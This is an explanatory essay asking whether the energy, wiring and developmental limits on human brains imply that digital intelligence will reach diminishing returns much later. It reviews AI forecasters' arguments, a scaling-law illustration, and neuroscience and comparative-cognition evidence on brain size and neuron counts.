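# Do the Biological Limits on Brains Mean That Digital Intelligence Will Reach Diminishing Returns Much Later Than Humans?

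## The argument from biological limits and what it needs to prove

The argument from biological limits concerns how far artificial intelligence (AI) can rise above human ability. A human brain weighs about three pounds and runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs use. It has to fit inside a skull, the body has to feed it, and it needs a long childhood before it can do much useful work. Because computers don't have to fit inside a skull or go through a childhood, many forecasters conclude that digital intelligence will keep gaining from extra resources well past the point at which human brains stopped growing.

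Whether that follows depends on some distinctions that are easy to miss. A farmer spreading fertiliser on a field may find that each sack raises the harvest by less than the one before, which economists call *diminishing returns*. The field reaches *saturation* when another sack adds almost nothing, because the wheat is already growing about as well as it can. The farmer will usually stop earlier, when one more sack costs as much as the extra wheat will sell for. This *stopping point* moves whenever the price of fertiliser changes. For minds, the sacks are neurons, computer chips or training data, and the harvest is *capability*, meaning how well a system performs cognitive tasks, as distinct from the results it achieves in the world.

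In these terms the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. *Cost.* Human brains stopped growing because of what more brain would have cost in energy, in size and in years of development.
2. *Escape.* Digital systems do not face those limits, or meet comparable ones only at a vastly larger scale.
3. *Continuation.* Capability keeps rising with scale beyond the human point.
4. *Conclusion.* So returns to digital intelligence diminish much later than returns to human brains did.

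Evidence for the cost and escape claims can show how hard resources are to supply and what constrains them, but not what they would do if supplied. The continuation claim therefore needs its own evidence.

### From warehouse-sized brains to superintelligence

Two papers from 2012 make the argument in nearly its present form. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon pointed out that volume and metabolism limit the human brain to under 100 billion neurons, while a machine "brain" could fill a warehouse. They granted that the algorithms would have to change to make good use of so much hardware. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Kaj Sotala observed that a digital mind can move to more powerful hardware, while people "cannot drastically upgrade their brains". As a reason to expect continued gains from more hardware,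 Sotala noted that brain size seems to correlate with intelligence among rats, among people and across species, and inferred that more parallel processing might make a mind more intelligent in general.

Sotala also gave Amdahl's law as a reason for caution. If a fraction f of a job can run in parallel, then n processors speed the job up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n). If 95% of a job can run in parallel, a million processors finish it just under 20 times faster than one does, and a billion would be hardly any faster. The spare processors can be used to work on a larger problem or evaluate more considerations at once. Still, a millionfold increase in hardware does not mean a millionfold increase in speed, let alone in capability.

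The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Bostrom wrote that cranial volume and metabolism most obviously limit the number of neurons, and that cooling, development time and *conduction delay* (the time a signal takes to travel along a nerve fibre) may also matter in larger brains. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second at most. For any two parts of a brain to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, the brain has to be smaller than about a tenth of a cubic metre. An electronic system that signals at the speed of light could be the size of a dwarf planet and still complete the exchange in that time. Bostrom called computer hardware "indefinitely scalable up to very high physical limits".

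All of that supports escape, but Bostrom gives much less space to continuation. He argues that modest differences in brain volume and wiring between humans and other apes had enormous consequences, so the far larger differences open to machines will "probably" have even more profound ones. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but it goes beyond the range of brains that biologists have been able to observe. Bostrom also mentions that a sperm whale's brain is five times the size of ours, which counts against inferring capability from size alone.

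Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, put the case more bluntly in the company's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). Legg said that a brain uses 20 watts, weighs a few pounds, and sends signals at 100 or 200 hertz that travel at 30 metres per second. A data centre can use 200 megawatts, weigh several million pounds, and send signals at 10 billion hertz that travel at the speed of light. Each of the data centre's figures is larger by six to eight *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. When considering whether human intelligence is the upper limit of what is possible, Legg said, "I think absolutely not." But all four figures measure what goes into a mind rather than how intelligent it is. Earlier in the conversation, Legg also allowed that in some areas, perhaps for reasons of computational complexity, even a superintelligence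 might not be much better than people.

Legg also co-wrote the fullest recent statement of the argument, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The paper is about what happens after AI reaches *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), defined as roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. It reserves the term *artificial superintelligence* (ASI) for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The paper lists six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers become more powerful.

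| Advantage | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Today's language models take in several books within seconds, and suitable sensors and actuators would widen the channel to the physical world |
| Internal processing speed | More computation speeds up thinking, through faster sequential steps or through more steps at once |
| Working memory and memorisation | Memory can be dramatically larger than a person's; current systems already memorise large parts of the internet |
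| Substrate independence | A system can move to a faster or more energy-efficient computer, possibly while it is running |
| Lossless replication | A copy carries over the memories as well as the code, so operators can back up, pause and restart systems at will |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Many copies can pool what each has learned, down to the raw learning signal |

Genewein and colleagues judge a plateau at or near the human level unlikely, at least when considering "the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". They base this on these six advantages and on the theory of machine intelligence. The advantages concern how much a digital system can take in, hold, copy or process. They leave open how much each increase adds to the system's capability, and Genewein and colleagues count faster processing as an advantage "even under diminishing returns".

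For a single system, Genewein and colleagues' theoretical evidence is mixed. It is based on AIXI, a mathematically defined ideal agent that does best on average across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. No computer can carry out AIXI's calculations, but some algorithms approximate it, and more computation provably improves them, so on this measure the human level is not a natural limit. However, brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal step of improvement. Genewein and colleagues expect the AI models in use today to gain from scale only up to a point, after which returns diminish and researchers need new ideas. The gains from giving a trained model more time to think level off rather quickly.

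This is why the judgement depends so much on collectives. Genewein and colleagues estimate that *effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. In their estimate, each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation, investment is 2.5 times as large, and algorithms need a third of the operations to do the same work. Ten years at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion, so for every AI instance that can run today, operators could run more instances than there are people. Even if each individual system stalled at the human level, a very large and fast organisation of them might not. That seems right, but how much a collective would gain as it grows is also unknown. Human groups benefit from parallel work and from the diversity of their members, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how far near-identical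 copies would benefit in the same way.

### Three relations

Every version of the argument passes through three separate relations, and evidence about one of them is often mistaken for evidence about another.

Continuation describes how capability responds to resources, and that relation could take very different forms. If each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by a fixed factor, exponential growth in compute yields only steady progress. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. Capability might also reach a ceiling. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) distinguishes limits on intelligence itself, on intelligence per unit of resource, on a hardware paradigm such as silicon, on an algorithmic paradigm such as neural networks, and on training data. He also distinguishes these from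 earlier stalls caused by flaws in the starting system. Escaping the constraints of skull size and metabolism would not remove all of these limits; it would not fix a shortage of data, for example. Ord adds that even with unlimited effective compute, current methods might not produce a system that excels at every kind of intellectual task, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

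The argument also has to connect greater capability to results in the world. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no amount of reading and reflection will reveal how cells age, because the experiments can run only as fast as the cells do. Genewein and colleagues accept much of this, and list the time that real-world processes take and the slowness of moving matter among the limits on any superintelligence. Such limits could make a large gain in capability worth little in one field and a great deal in another, but they do not imply that the gain is impossible.

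The remaining relation is that cheaper resources move the stopping point further out, for digital systems as for anything else. Sotala gives the example of a digital worker's owner, who profits from making more copies until a new copy costs as much to run as it can earn. Running digital systems costs money for electricity, chips and moving data between chips. Ultimately, they also face the *Landauer limit*, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature. Digital systems that escape biological limits therefore still face prices and limits, though the prices are lower and the limits more distant.

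A neighbour who sees the farmer stop at ten sacks of fertiliser, and learns that fertiliser was expensive that year, still can't tell whether twenty sacks would have grown more wheat. The yield might have climbed steadily up to fifty sacks or gone flat at eleven, and at that year's price the farmer would have stopped at ten either way. Similarly, even if biological limits stopped brains from growing and computers escape those limits, capability might keep climbing for many orders of magnitude or level off just above the human level.

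We can still learn a little from the stopping point. If the tenth sack was worth its high price, the harvest was still rising at a fair rate up to ten sacks. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so the last increase in it presumably brought enough reproductive benefit to outweigh that burden when it evolved. This is some evidence that capability had not already saturated well below the present human brain size. But it only concerns returns up to that size, not beyond it, and evolution measures those returns in surviving offspring, which need not track skill at physics or programming.

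### An illustration with numbers

A small calculation makes the gap between cheaper scale and greater capability concrete. It is an illustration, not a measurement of any brain or machine. Let a system of size N make errors at the rate

error = E + A·N^(−a)

E is the *irreducible error*, which remains no matter how capable the system is, because the task or the data contain some randomness. The other term is the reducible error, which shrinks as N grows. When researchers fit a formula like this to real networks, it is called a *scaling law*, and a is its *scaling exponent*. With a smaller exponent, the reducible error shrinks more slowly as N grows.

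Suppose that removing one unit of error is worth V, and that each unit of size costs c. One more unit of size lowers the error by about a·A·N^(−a−1), so it is worth V times that. Growth pays for as long as this exceeds c. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the stopping point:

N* = (a·A·V/c)^(1/(1+a))

We can compare a fairly steep curve with a shallow one when c falls a millionfold, which is roughly the ratio Legg had in mind. Researchers have fitted exponents close to those of both curves to real networks.

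| | a = 0.3 | a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the stopping point N* | about 41,000 times | about 520,000 times |
| Reducible error left, as a share of its old value | about 4% | about 52% |
| Growth in size needed to halve the reducible error | about 10 times | about a million times |

Cheaper scale moves the stopping point further out on both curves, but the exponent determines how much the system improves as a result. On the steep curve, the gains come early, so the value of a further unit soon drops to the new, lower price. On the shallow curve, that value falls more slowly, so the system grows larger but improves less.

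This calculation rests on several assumptions, which bias the result in different directions. The formula assumes that reducible error keeps falling as size increases. If the curve went flat at the old stopping point, the millionfold price cut would bring no improvement. Irreducible error can also make the difference between the exponents matter much less. If chance accounted for nine tenths of the original error, total error would fall by just under 10% on the steep curve and by about 5% on the shallow one. The calculation also holds V constant, which treats every unit of error removed as equally valuable. In many jobs, though, value depends on how long a system can work before it makes a mistake. If E is zero and mistakes arrive at a steady rate, the steep curve makes the average run between mistakes about 24 times as long, and even the shallow curve nearly doubles it, which could be worth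 a lot in work that fails at the first mistake.

The formula also shows a problem with the conclusion's wording. Returns diminish from the first unit for both brains and machines, so diminishing returns can't begin later for one than for the other. The stopping point or saturation, however, can come "much later." Lower costs are enough to delay the stopping point, but the conclusion is of much interest only if worthwhile capability lies between the old stopping point and the new one.

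Whether returns diminish depends on how performance is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating. Elo is a logarithm of an underlying strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured by that strength, the programs have improved exponentially. Similarly, the same improvement in play can show increasing returns on one scale and diminishing returns on another. So a claim that returns diminish near the human level means little until someone specifies the task and the unit of measurement.

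The main disagreements concern different parts of the argument. Kelly most directly challenges the claim that gains continue past the human level, asking what evidence anyone has that the limit of intelligence "is not us". *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) is milder. It grants that electronic machines probably have much higher physical limits than brains, but finds little reason to think that the limits of intelligence itself are far beyond our own. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) lists obstacles taken from the philosopher David Chalmers, including local maxima, which are designs that no small change improves even though better designs exist elsewhere. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives the view that AI research will meet diminishing returns as the easy discoveries run out, and that one slow component can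 hold back the rest. Kelly also rejects the idea of a single ladder of intelligence with a human rung on it, arguing that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking that vary separately. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contend that in some important real-world tasks, such as forecasting, chance leaves little room to do better than trained people. On the other side, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human evolution is evidence for continued gains, because our ancestors' brains would not have kept growing if the returns had been falling off sharply.

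## Physiology: what more neurons would cost a human body

Of the three premises, the one about the demands neurons place on the body is the easiest for biologists to test, because they can measure what a brain consumes. A limit on brain size could be absolute, whatever food or time an animal had, or it could be one that a better-fed or slower-breeding animal could exceed. In the second case, the present size would be a stopping point under current conditions, like the farmer's ten sacks.

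### Energy

An adult brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy, according to *From fossils to mind*, a 2023 review of human brain evolution. Hofman estimates in *Evolution of the human brain* (2014) that the brain uses 15 watts, while Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick estimate 50 watts in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* (1995).

Most of this energy goes on signalling. A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane by pumping sodium ions out and potassium ions in. When the neuron fires, ions rush back through channels in the membrane and a pulse travels down its output fibre, the *axon*. The pumps then have to move the ions back. At the *synapse*, the junction with the next cell, the pulse usually releases a chemical called glutamate. This lets ions into the receiving cell, which has to pump them out again.

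*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001) used anatomical and physiological data to estimate how rodent grey matter divides its signaling energy. Pulses took 47%, the effects of glutamate on receiving cells 34%, the resting voltage 13% and the recycling of glutamate 3%. A later budget in *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* attributes about 50% to the receiving cells, 22% to pulses and 20% to the resting voltage. According to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, the estimates changed partly because older budgets had overstated the energy used by pulses, which let in only about 25% more sodium than the theoretical minimum.

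A mental task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5%, according to *The restless brain*. A person with a larger brain would therefore need extra food every day, even on days with nothing difficult to think about.

In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that rodent and primate brains use energy in proportion to their number of neurons, at about 6 kilocalories a day per billion. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain need about 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts. Doubling the number of neurons would add another 516 kilocalories a day, about as much as two chocolate bars contain.

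That rate is an average, and energy use varies widely among neurons in the same brain. *From fossils to mind* reports that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds about 80% of the neurons but uses only about 10% of the energy, while the cerebral cortex holds about 20% and uses nearly 60%. So a cortical neuron uses, on average, more than 20 times as much energy as a cerebellar one. An animal that added only cortex would need about 18 kilocalories a day for each billion neurons added, three times the average.

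Two chocolate bars cost very little to someone who lives near a supermarket, but a wild ape has to find and chew the equivalent in leaves and fruit. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, calculated how many hours that would take. For each of 11 species of non-human primate, they estimated the daily energy need from body mass and divided it by the hours the animal spends feeding. Hourly intake turned out to grow with roughly the square root of body mass, more slowly than the body's needs do. Setting a day's intake equal to a day's needs gives

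H × 25.4 × M^0.526 = 70 × M^0.75 + 6 × N

Here H is the hours of feeding per day, M the body mass in kilograms, and N the number of neurons in billions. The first term on the right is what the body uses and the second is what the brain uses.

For a fixed number of feeding hours a day (H), the number of neurons that a body can support rises and then falls as the body grows. A small animal can't gather enough food, and a large one uses nearly everything it gathers to maintain its body. Eight hours of feeding a day will support at most 53 billion neurons, in a body of 24 kilograms. Ten hours, about the most that observers have recorded for gorillas, will support 113 billion in a body of 64 kilograms. A human on an ape's raw diet would have to feed for more than nine hours a day. By the formula, eight hours would give a 70-kilogram body enough energy for about 34 billion neurons, well under half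 of what we have. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that our ancestors probably got past this limit by cooking, which makes food easier to chew and digest.

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel used the real feeding times of baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans to estimate hourly intake, so the formula's rough match to those same times is weaker support than it seems. The data also come from animals that live mostly on plants, so they don't show how fast an ancestor with stone tools and access to meat could have eaten.

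Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, rebuilt the model so that hourly energy intake does not depend on body mass. They report that at 500 kilocalories an hour, a 70-kilogram human could support 100 billion neurons on five hours of foraging a day. (Their formula gives closer to six hours if the person is moderately active.) They also reject the cooking explanation, because clear evidence that people controlled fire begins about 790,000 years ago, long after brains had started to expand. In their own experiment, cooking meat did not increase the energy that mice got from it.

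The same paper calls a trade-off between body and brain unlikely because a gorilla could support tens of billions of extra neurons by losing about 10 kilograms, but that loss is itself a trade-off, though a small one. Both teams assume that an animal can support more neurons by eating more, but they disagree about how easily our ancestors could get the food. Doubling the neurons in a human brain would take a little over two more hours of feeding a day on the raw ape diet, or about one more hour at 500 kilocalories an hour.

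Other parts of the energy supply also leave room for more neurons. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, argues that energy constrains the cortex strongly only if its blood supply is outside a certain range, and that otherwise the constraint is "rather soft". Blood also carries away heat, and Cochrane and colleagues calculated that overheating alone would not limit a brain like ours until it was at least ten times as wide, or a thousand times the volume. Blood vessels would become a problem sooner, because they already fill about a fourteenth of the brain's volume and that share doubles each time the brain's diameter doubles.

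### Wiring

A larger brain would also be harder to connect, and more food would not solve that problem. If every unit in a network links directly to every other, n units need n(n − 1) one-way links, so ten units need 90 and a hundred need 9,900. Brains avoid this by linking most neurons only to others nearby, but even the sparser long-distance links take up a growing share of the space as brains get larger.

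This is largely a matter of geometry. The cortex is a thin, folded sheet of *grey matter*, which contains the cell bodies and local connections. The long-distance axons run beneath it as *white matter*, coloured by myelin, a fatty insulation. Werbos and Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, cite a rule that across 59 mammal species, white matter grows as grey matter to the power 1.23, so doubling the grey matter multiplies the white matter by about 2.3. White matter makes up 9% of the brain in a pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, and about 35% in a human. Hofman's trend line for monkeys, apes and humans predicts that white matter would fill about half of a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, a little over twice the size of ours.

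Longer fibres also mean longer conduction delays. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but they take up much more space. Speed grows with the square root of the diameter in a bare axon, and in proportion to the diameter in a myelinated one (Desai-Chowdhry, Brummer and Savage, 2022, *How axon and dendrite branching are guided*). Doubling the speed of a bare axon takes four times the diameter and 16 times the volume for the same length. With myelin, it takes twice the diameter and four times the volume. The extra volume pushes neurons further apart, which makes the fibres even longer.

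In *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, Wen and Chklovskii (2005) first consider a cluster in which every neuron runs close enough to every other to form a synapse. Signals travel slowly through very thin wires, but very thick wires take up most of the space, so thickening them further increases distances faster than it increases speeds. The delay is therefore shortest at an intermediate thickness, and this minimum delay grows as the number of neurons to the power two thirds. If the longest tolerable delay is about a millisecond, the cluster can contain about 10,000 neurons, roughly as many as a *cortical column*, the small block of tissue that many neuroscientists regard as the cortex's basic unit. Connecting all of the roughly 10 billion neurons in the human neocortex this way would produce delays of several seconds.

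Delays are far shorter if each neuron sends only one long axon to a distant cluster. Suppose that N of these axons, each of thickness D, cross a brain of width L. Together they take up a volume of about N·L·D². If they fill most of the brain, that volume is about L³, so L = √N·D. Signals travel at a speed B·D, where B is a constant for myelinated fibres. The delay is then

T = L/(B·D) = √N/B

Axon thickness doesn't affect the average delay, because thicker axons carry signals faster but enlarge the brain by the same factor. The delay is about 20 milliseconds in the human neocortex and about 0.6 in a mouse's. Wen and Chklovskii intend these as order-of-magnitude estimates, but the formula is still useful because it sets no maximum brain size. Doubling the number of neurons makes the average delay about 40% longer. A hundred times as many neurons would make it ten times as long, or about a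 fifth of a second, which would be a serious handicap for an animal that has to dodge predators.

Larger brains also cope by dividing into more specialised areas and giving their left and right halves different jobs, which reduces the need for long connections. Biologists long regarded such specialisation as a mark of intelligence. But in Douglas Fox's 2011 Scientific American article *The Limits of Intelligence*, the neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that brains specialise to get round the connection problem, and that specialisation "doesn't tell us that the brain is smarter".

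### How large a brain of this design could usefully grow

Hofman tried to calculate the size at which a brain like ours would stop benefiting from growth by extending the trends for grey and white matter to brains larger than any living primate's. In his model, the neocortex takes up a growing share of the brain as the brain gets larger. The subcortical parts, which for Hofman include the cerebellum and the brain stem, grow at first. They reach a maximum of 366 cubic centimetres in a brain of 3,575 cubic centimetres, then shrink as the neocortex takes up their space. In a brain of about 8,750 cubic centimetres, there would be no room left for them. Hofman takes the subcortical peak as the point of greatest processing power, and places modern humans at about two thirds of that maximum.

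Hofman describes an earlier model by Prothero and Sundsten of how the cortex folds as the brain grows. Fibres enter and leave each fold through an opening at its base. In the model, a larger brain folds more, but the total area of these openings starts to fall once the brain exceeds about 2,800 cubic centimetres. Beyond that size, the cortex would continue to expand but have less access to the rest of the brain.

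Cochrane and colleagues instead defined intelligence as the amount of stored memory that a brain can compare with incoming signals in a given time. They found that performance has a broad plateau that peaks at about twice the present brain volume, and that humans are 20–30% below the peak. Doubling the volume would therefore raise performance by about 25–40%. They also found that a brain that quadrupled in volume just to make room for faster axons would process information only about 25% faster, and that the additional blood vessels would reduce the gain to 15%.

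All three peaks lie between two and 2.6 times the volume of a human brain, which is about 1,400 cubic centimetres. If they are roughly right, our brains stopped growing well before wiring made further growth useless, as we'd expect if the demands of a larger brain on the body stopped them. The models also suggest that the gains from more tissue were already getting small. But none of them includes a measure of how well an animal thinks. Hofman's figure of two thirds is a position on a curve of subcortical volume, so it doesn't mean the best possible brain would be 50% cleverer than ours.

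The ceilings also depend on the assumption that a larger brain would keep the present design. Hofman acknowledges this and accepts that new structures, or further specialisation of existing ones, could evolve. The differences between rodent and primate brains are a good reason to take this possibility seriously. Fox reports that the neuroscientist Jon Kaas and colleagues discovered that neurons get larger as the brain does in rodents, while most barely change in primates. A rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Rodent white matter also increases much faster with the number of neurons, with an exponent of about 2.01 against 1.08 in primates, according to Werbos and Wack. A biologist who had studied only rodents and assumed constant design would have wrongly concluded that the human brain was impossible.

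### Smaller cells and faster fibres

Primates escaped the rodent pattern once, and Fox's article describes other possible changes to the brain's design, each with a drawback. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes pulses only about 40% faster. More connections between the two halves of the brain would enlarge the cable that joins them. If its axons also thickened enough to prevent longer delays, the cable would push the halves so far apart that the added distance would cancel the benefit.

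Shrinking the neurons avoids both problems, because it brings cells closer together and fits more of them into the same skull. But random noise limits how small they can get. The channels that let ions through the membrane are single protein molecules, and heat alone can make them flip open or shut. A stiffer channel would be more reliable but take more energy to open. Neurons therefore use many unreliable channels, whose errors mostly average out, but a very thin axon has too few for this to work. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and collaborators calculated that at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, one channel opening by accident can set off a pulse. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false pulses a second. Slightly thinner axons would produce more than 100.

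This is the closest thing to a hard limit in the brain's physiology. An axon built from these proteins could not work at half that width, however much food the person ate. But the limit applies only to how small each component can be, so a brain could still grow by adding more components of the same size. Laughlin expects diminishing returns for brain function as a whole and doubts that there is any absolute ceiling.

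### Birth and childhood

A baby's head has to fit through a pelvis that its mother also uses for walking upright. According to the birth-canal hypothesis, this stopped human heads from getting bigger. Even if the pelvis limits the size of a newborn's head, it doesn't set the size of an adult's, because the brain keeps growing after birth. Hofman thinks the pelvis is unlikely to limit human brain growth, and suggests that adult brains could expand further without any radical change in how they develop before and just after birth.

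The maternal-energy hypothesis holds that brain size is limited by how much energy a mother can supply early in her offspring's development. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes this hypothesis as well supported for humans and large-brained apes, but not for mammals in general. A rival, the expensive-tissue hypothesis, holds that larger brains evolved through reductions in other organs that use a lot of energy, such as the gut. Cornélio and colleagues cite a study of 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, that found no such trade-off after accounting for body fat.

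How fixed this limit is depends on whether it comes from the pelvis or from the mother's energy supply. A narrow birth canal would be a nearly fixed limit for an animal without surgeons, but a Caesarean section gets around it. Surgery can't increase a mother's energy supply, but that limit is more flexible because she can eat better or have fewer children, further apart.

A larger brain would raise the body's energy needs most in childhood. When a child's brain is forming connections fastest, it uses more than 60% of the body's resting energy, according to *From fossils to mind*. If the brain doubled in size and used the same energy per gram, an adult would need about 20% more energy at rest, but a child at this stage would need about 60% more. The child would have to get more food or have less energy left for growing the rest of its body.

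A longer childhood also postpones reproduction. Hofman observes that among primates, selection for larger brains goes together with single births, later maturity and longer generations. Over the past 2.5 million years, our ancestors' brains more than tripled in size while their lifespans roughly doubled. Each extra year before adulthood is another year in which an individual may die without having children. Only a species whose young usually survive can sustain many such years, so whether a larger brain is an advantage depends on how dangerous life is as well as on how much food is available.

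### Limits of tissue and limits of space

Many of these burdens, from hours spent feeding to a long childhood, exist only because brains are living tissue. A computer's signals don't depend on protein channels that flip open at body temperature. Its builders can also start from a new design instead of modifying the neurons animals already have, as evolution must.

The geometry of wiring applies to any network. Links multiply just as fast among processors as among neurons, and every long-distance link takes up space. Sending information also takes energy in both. Werbos and Wack argue that AI now faces the same communication overhead as brains, and *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives the example of computer hardware, where fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

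Wen and Chklovskii's calculation lets us estimate roughly how large a machine could get before distance slowed its signals as much as it slows the brain's. Ten billion wires, each a micrometre thick, would fill a cube about 10 centimetres wide, much like the axons in their model. A signal at the speed of light would cross it in a third of a nanosecond, about 60 million times faster than the 20 milliseconds they estimate for the human neocortex. The machine's delay would still grow with the square root of the number of wires, like the brain's. Leaving aside power and cooling, the delay would reach 20 milliseconds only when the machine was about 6,000 kilometres wide.

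## Comparisons across species and fossil ancestors

Other species and our fossil ancestors offer some evidence of how much an animal would gain from a larger brain, which we can't tell from the brain's energy use. Mammal brains vary about 100,000-fold in mass, and fossil skulls show how brain size increased in our lineage. To interpret this evidence, we need to know how many neurons these brains contain, and brain mass is a poor guide to that number.

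### Neurons and brain mass

Older estimates often multiplied the volume of a brain region by the density of neurons in a few small patches, which may not have been typical. Herculano-Houzel's laboratory instead breaks brain tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei and counts those. Using this method, Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reported how brain mass M grows with the number of neurons N:

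rodents: M ∝ N^1.55

primates: M ∝ N^1.06

Among rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy. Among primates, it is only 11 times as heavy, because neurons stay about the same size as their number increases. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and has 3.7 billion neurons, while the brain of a capybara, a rodent, weighs 75 grams and has only 1.6 billion.

Human brains fit the primate pattern. The formula predicts 93 billion neurons for a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms, and the human brain has 86 billion. A rodent brain of that mass would have about 12 billion.

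As the cerebral cortex gains neurons, its mass grows more slowly in primates than in other mammals. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compared 41 species from six groups. Cortical mass grows as the number of cortical neurons to the power 1.09 in primates, against 1.69 in the other five groups. The researchers suggest that when primates branched off, some change almost stopped their cortical neurons from getting larger as the cortex gained more of them.

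Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) found in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Parrots and members of the crow family also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. The University of Vienna's *Birds Pack More Neurons into Smaller Brains* suggests that flight favoured lighter brains. A brain as heavy as ours with twice the neuron density would hold about 170 billion neurons, but nobody has shown that such a brain is possible.

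The number of neurons that fit into a skull depends heavily on how a lineage builds its cells. That supports the view that some limits on human brains are accidents of ancestry. It doesn't show what the extra neurons would achieve, though. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* points out that birds lack pyramidal neurons, the cells whose long fibres link distant parts of the mammalian cortex, and so may need more neurons for the same computation.

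### Neuron counts and test scores

If more neurons make animals more capable, species with more neurons should do better on tests. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes a study in which MacLean and colleagues gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, the animal learned that food was always in a certain place, then watched the experimenter move it somewhere else. Searching the old place counted as an error. In the other, the animal had to reach around the side of a transparent cylinder instead of grabbing directly at the food inside. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success.

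*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reports that the correlation is significant among monkeys and apes but absent among the other mammals. Monkeys and apes were also the only group to do better than chance on the task with the moved food, so the other groups' scores on that task can't show whether their larger-brained species are more capable.

Some small-brained animals do surprisingly well on tasks of this kind. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds match apes at holding back an unhelpful movement. *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks* found that guppies also do well, with brains over 100 times smaller than the smallest in MacLean and colleagues' study. Densely packed neurons might explain the birds' performance, but they can hardly explain the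 guppies'. If a guppy can do as well as many mammals on a task, the task probably measures little of what makes some mammals more intelligent than others.

Other tests also give mixed results. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites work linking brain size to tool use, social learning and innovation in mammals and birds, but describes the idea that brain size predicts cognitive ability as "highly controversial". *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* finds that among primates, body size seems to predict cognitive scores better than brain size does. A larger body is unlikely to make an animal more intelligent, so both measures may be proxies for something else.

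Comparing animals within one species removes many of these complications. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* shows that guppies bred for larger brains have more neurons. These guppies also seem to perform better, according to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, but researchers found no similar effect of neuron number in laboratory mice.

Even a strong correlation would not show whether returns increase or diminish, because test scores have no natural unit. Herculano-Houzel notes that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, which have about three times as many as baboons. She expects cognitive ability to grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination. That would mean increasing returns, but the number of possible combinations can grow far faster than the number of useful ones, and she grants that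 the differences in ability are hard to quantify.

### The argument from growing brains

The fossil record provides evidence that doesn't depend on testing animals. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) bases much of his case for continued gains on the growth of our ancestors' brains.

The argument begins with an animal in evolutionary equilibrium, whose body can use energy in any organ. If a little more energy produced more surviving offspring when used by the immune system than by the brain, selection would favour smaller brains and stronger immune systems until extra energy brought the same benefit in both.

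Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. Yudkowsky compares this to getting more efficient light bulbs. People whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting, but people in dim rooms may spend more, because each unit of electricity now gives them more light. Economists call this increase the Jevons paradox. Similarly, a more efficient brain should shrink if its owner already outwits everything it needs to, or if extra neurons add little to its thinking. Yet the brains of *hominins*, meaning humans and our extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that during this growth, larger brains considerably improved cognition, and better cognition considerably improved fitness.

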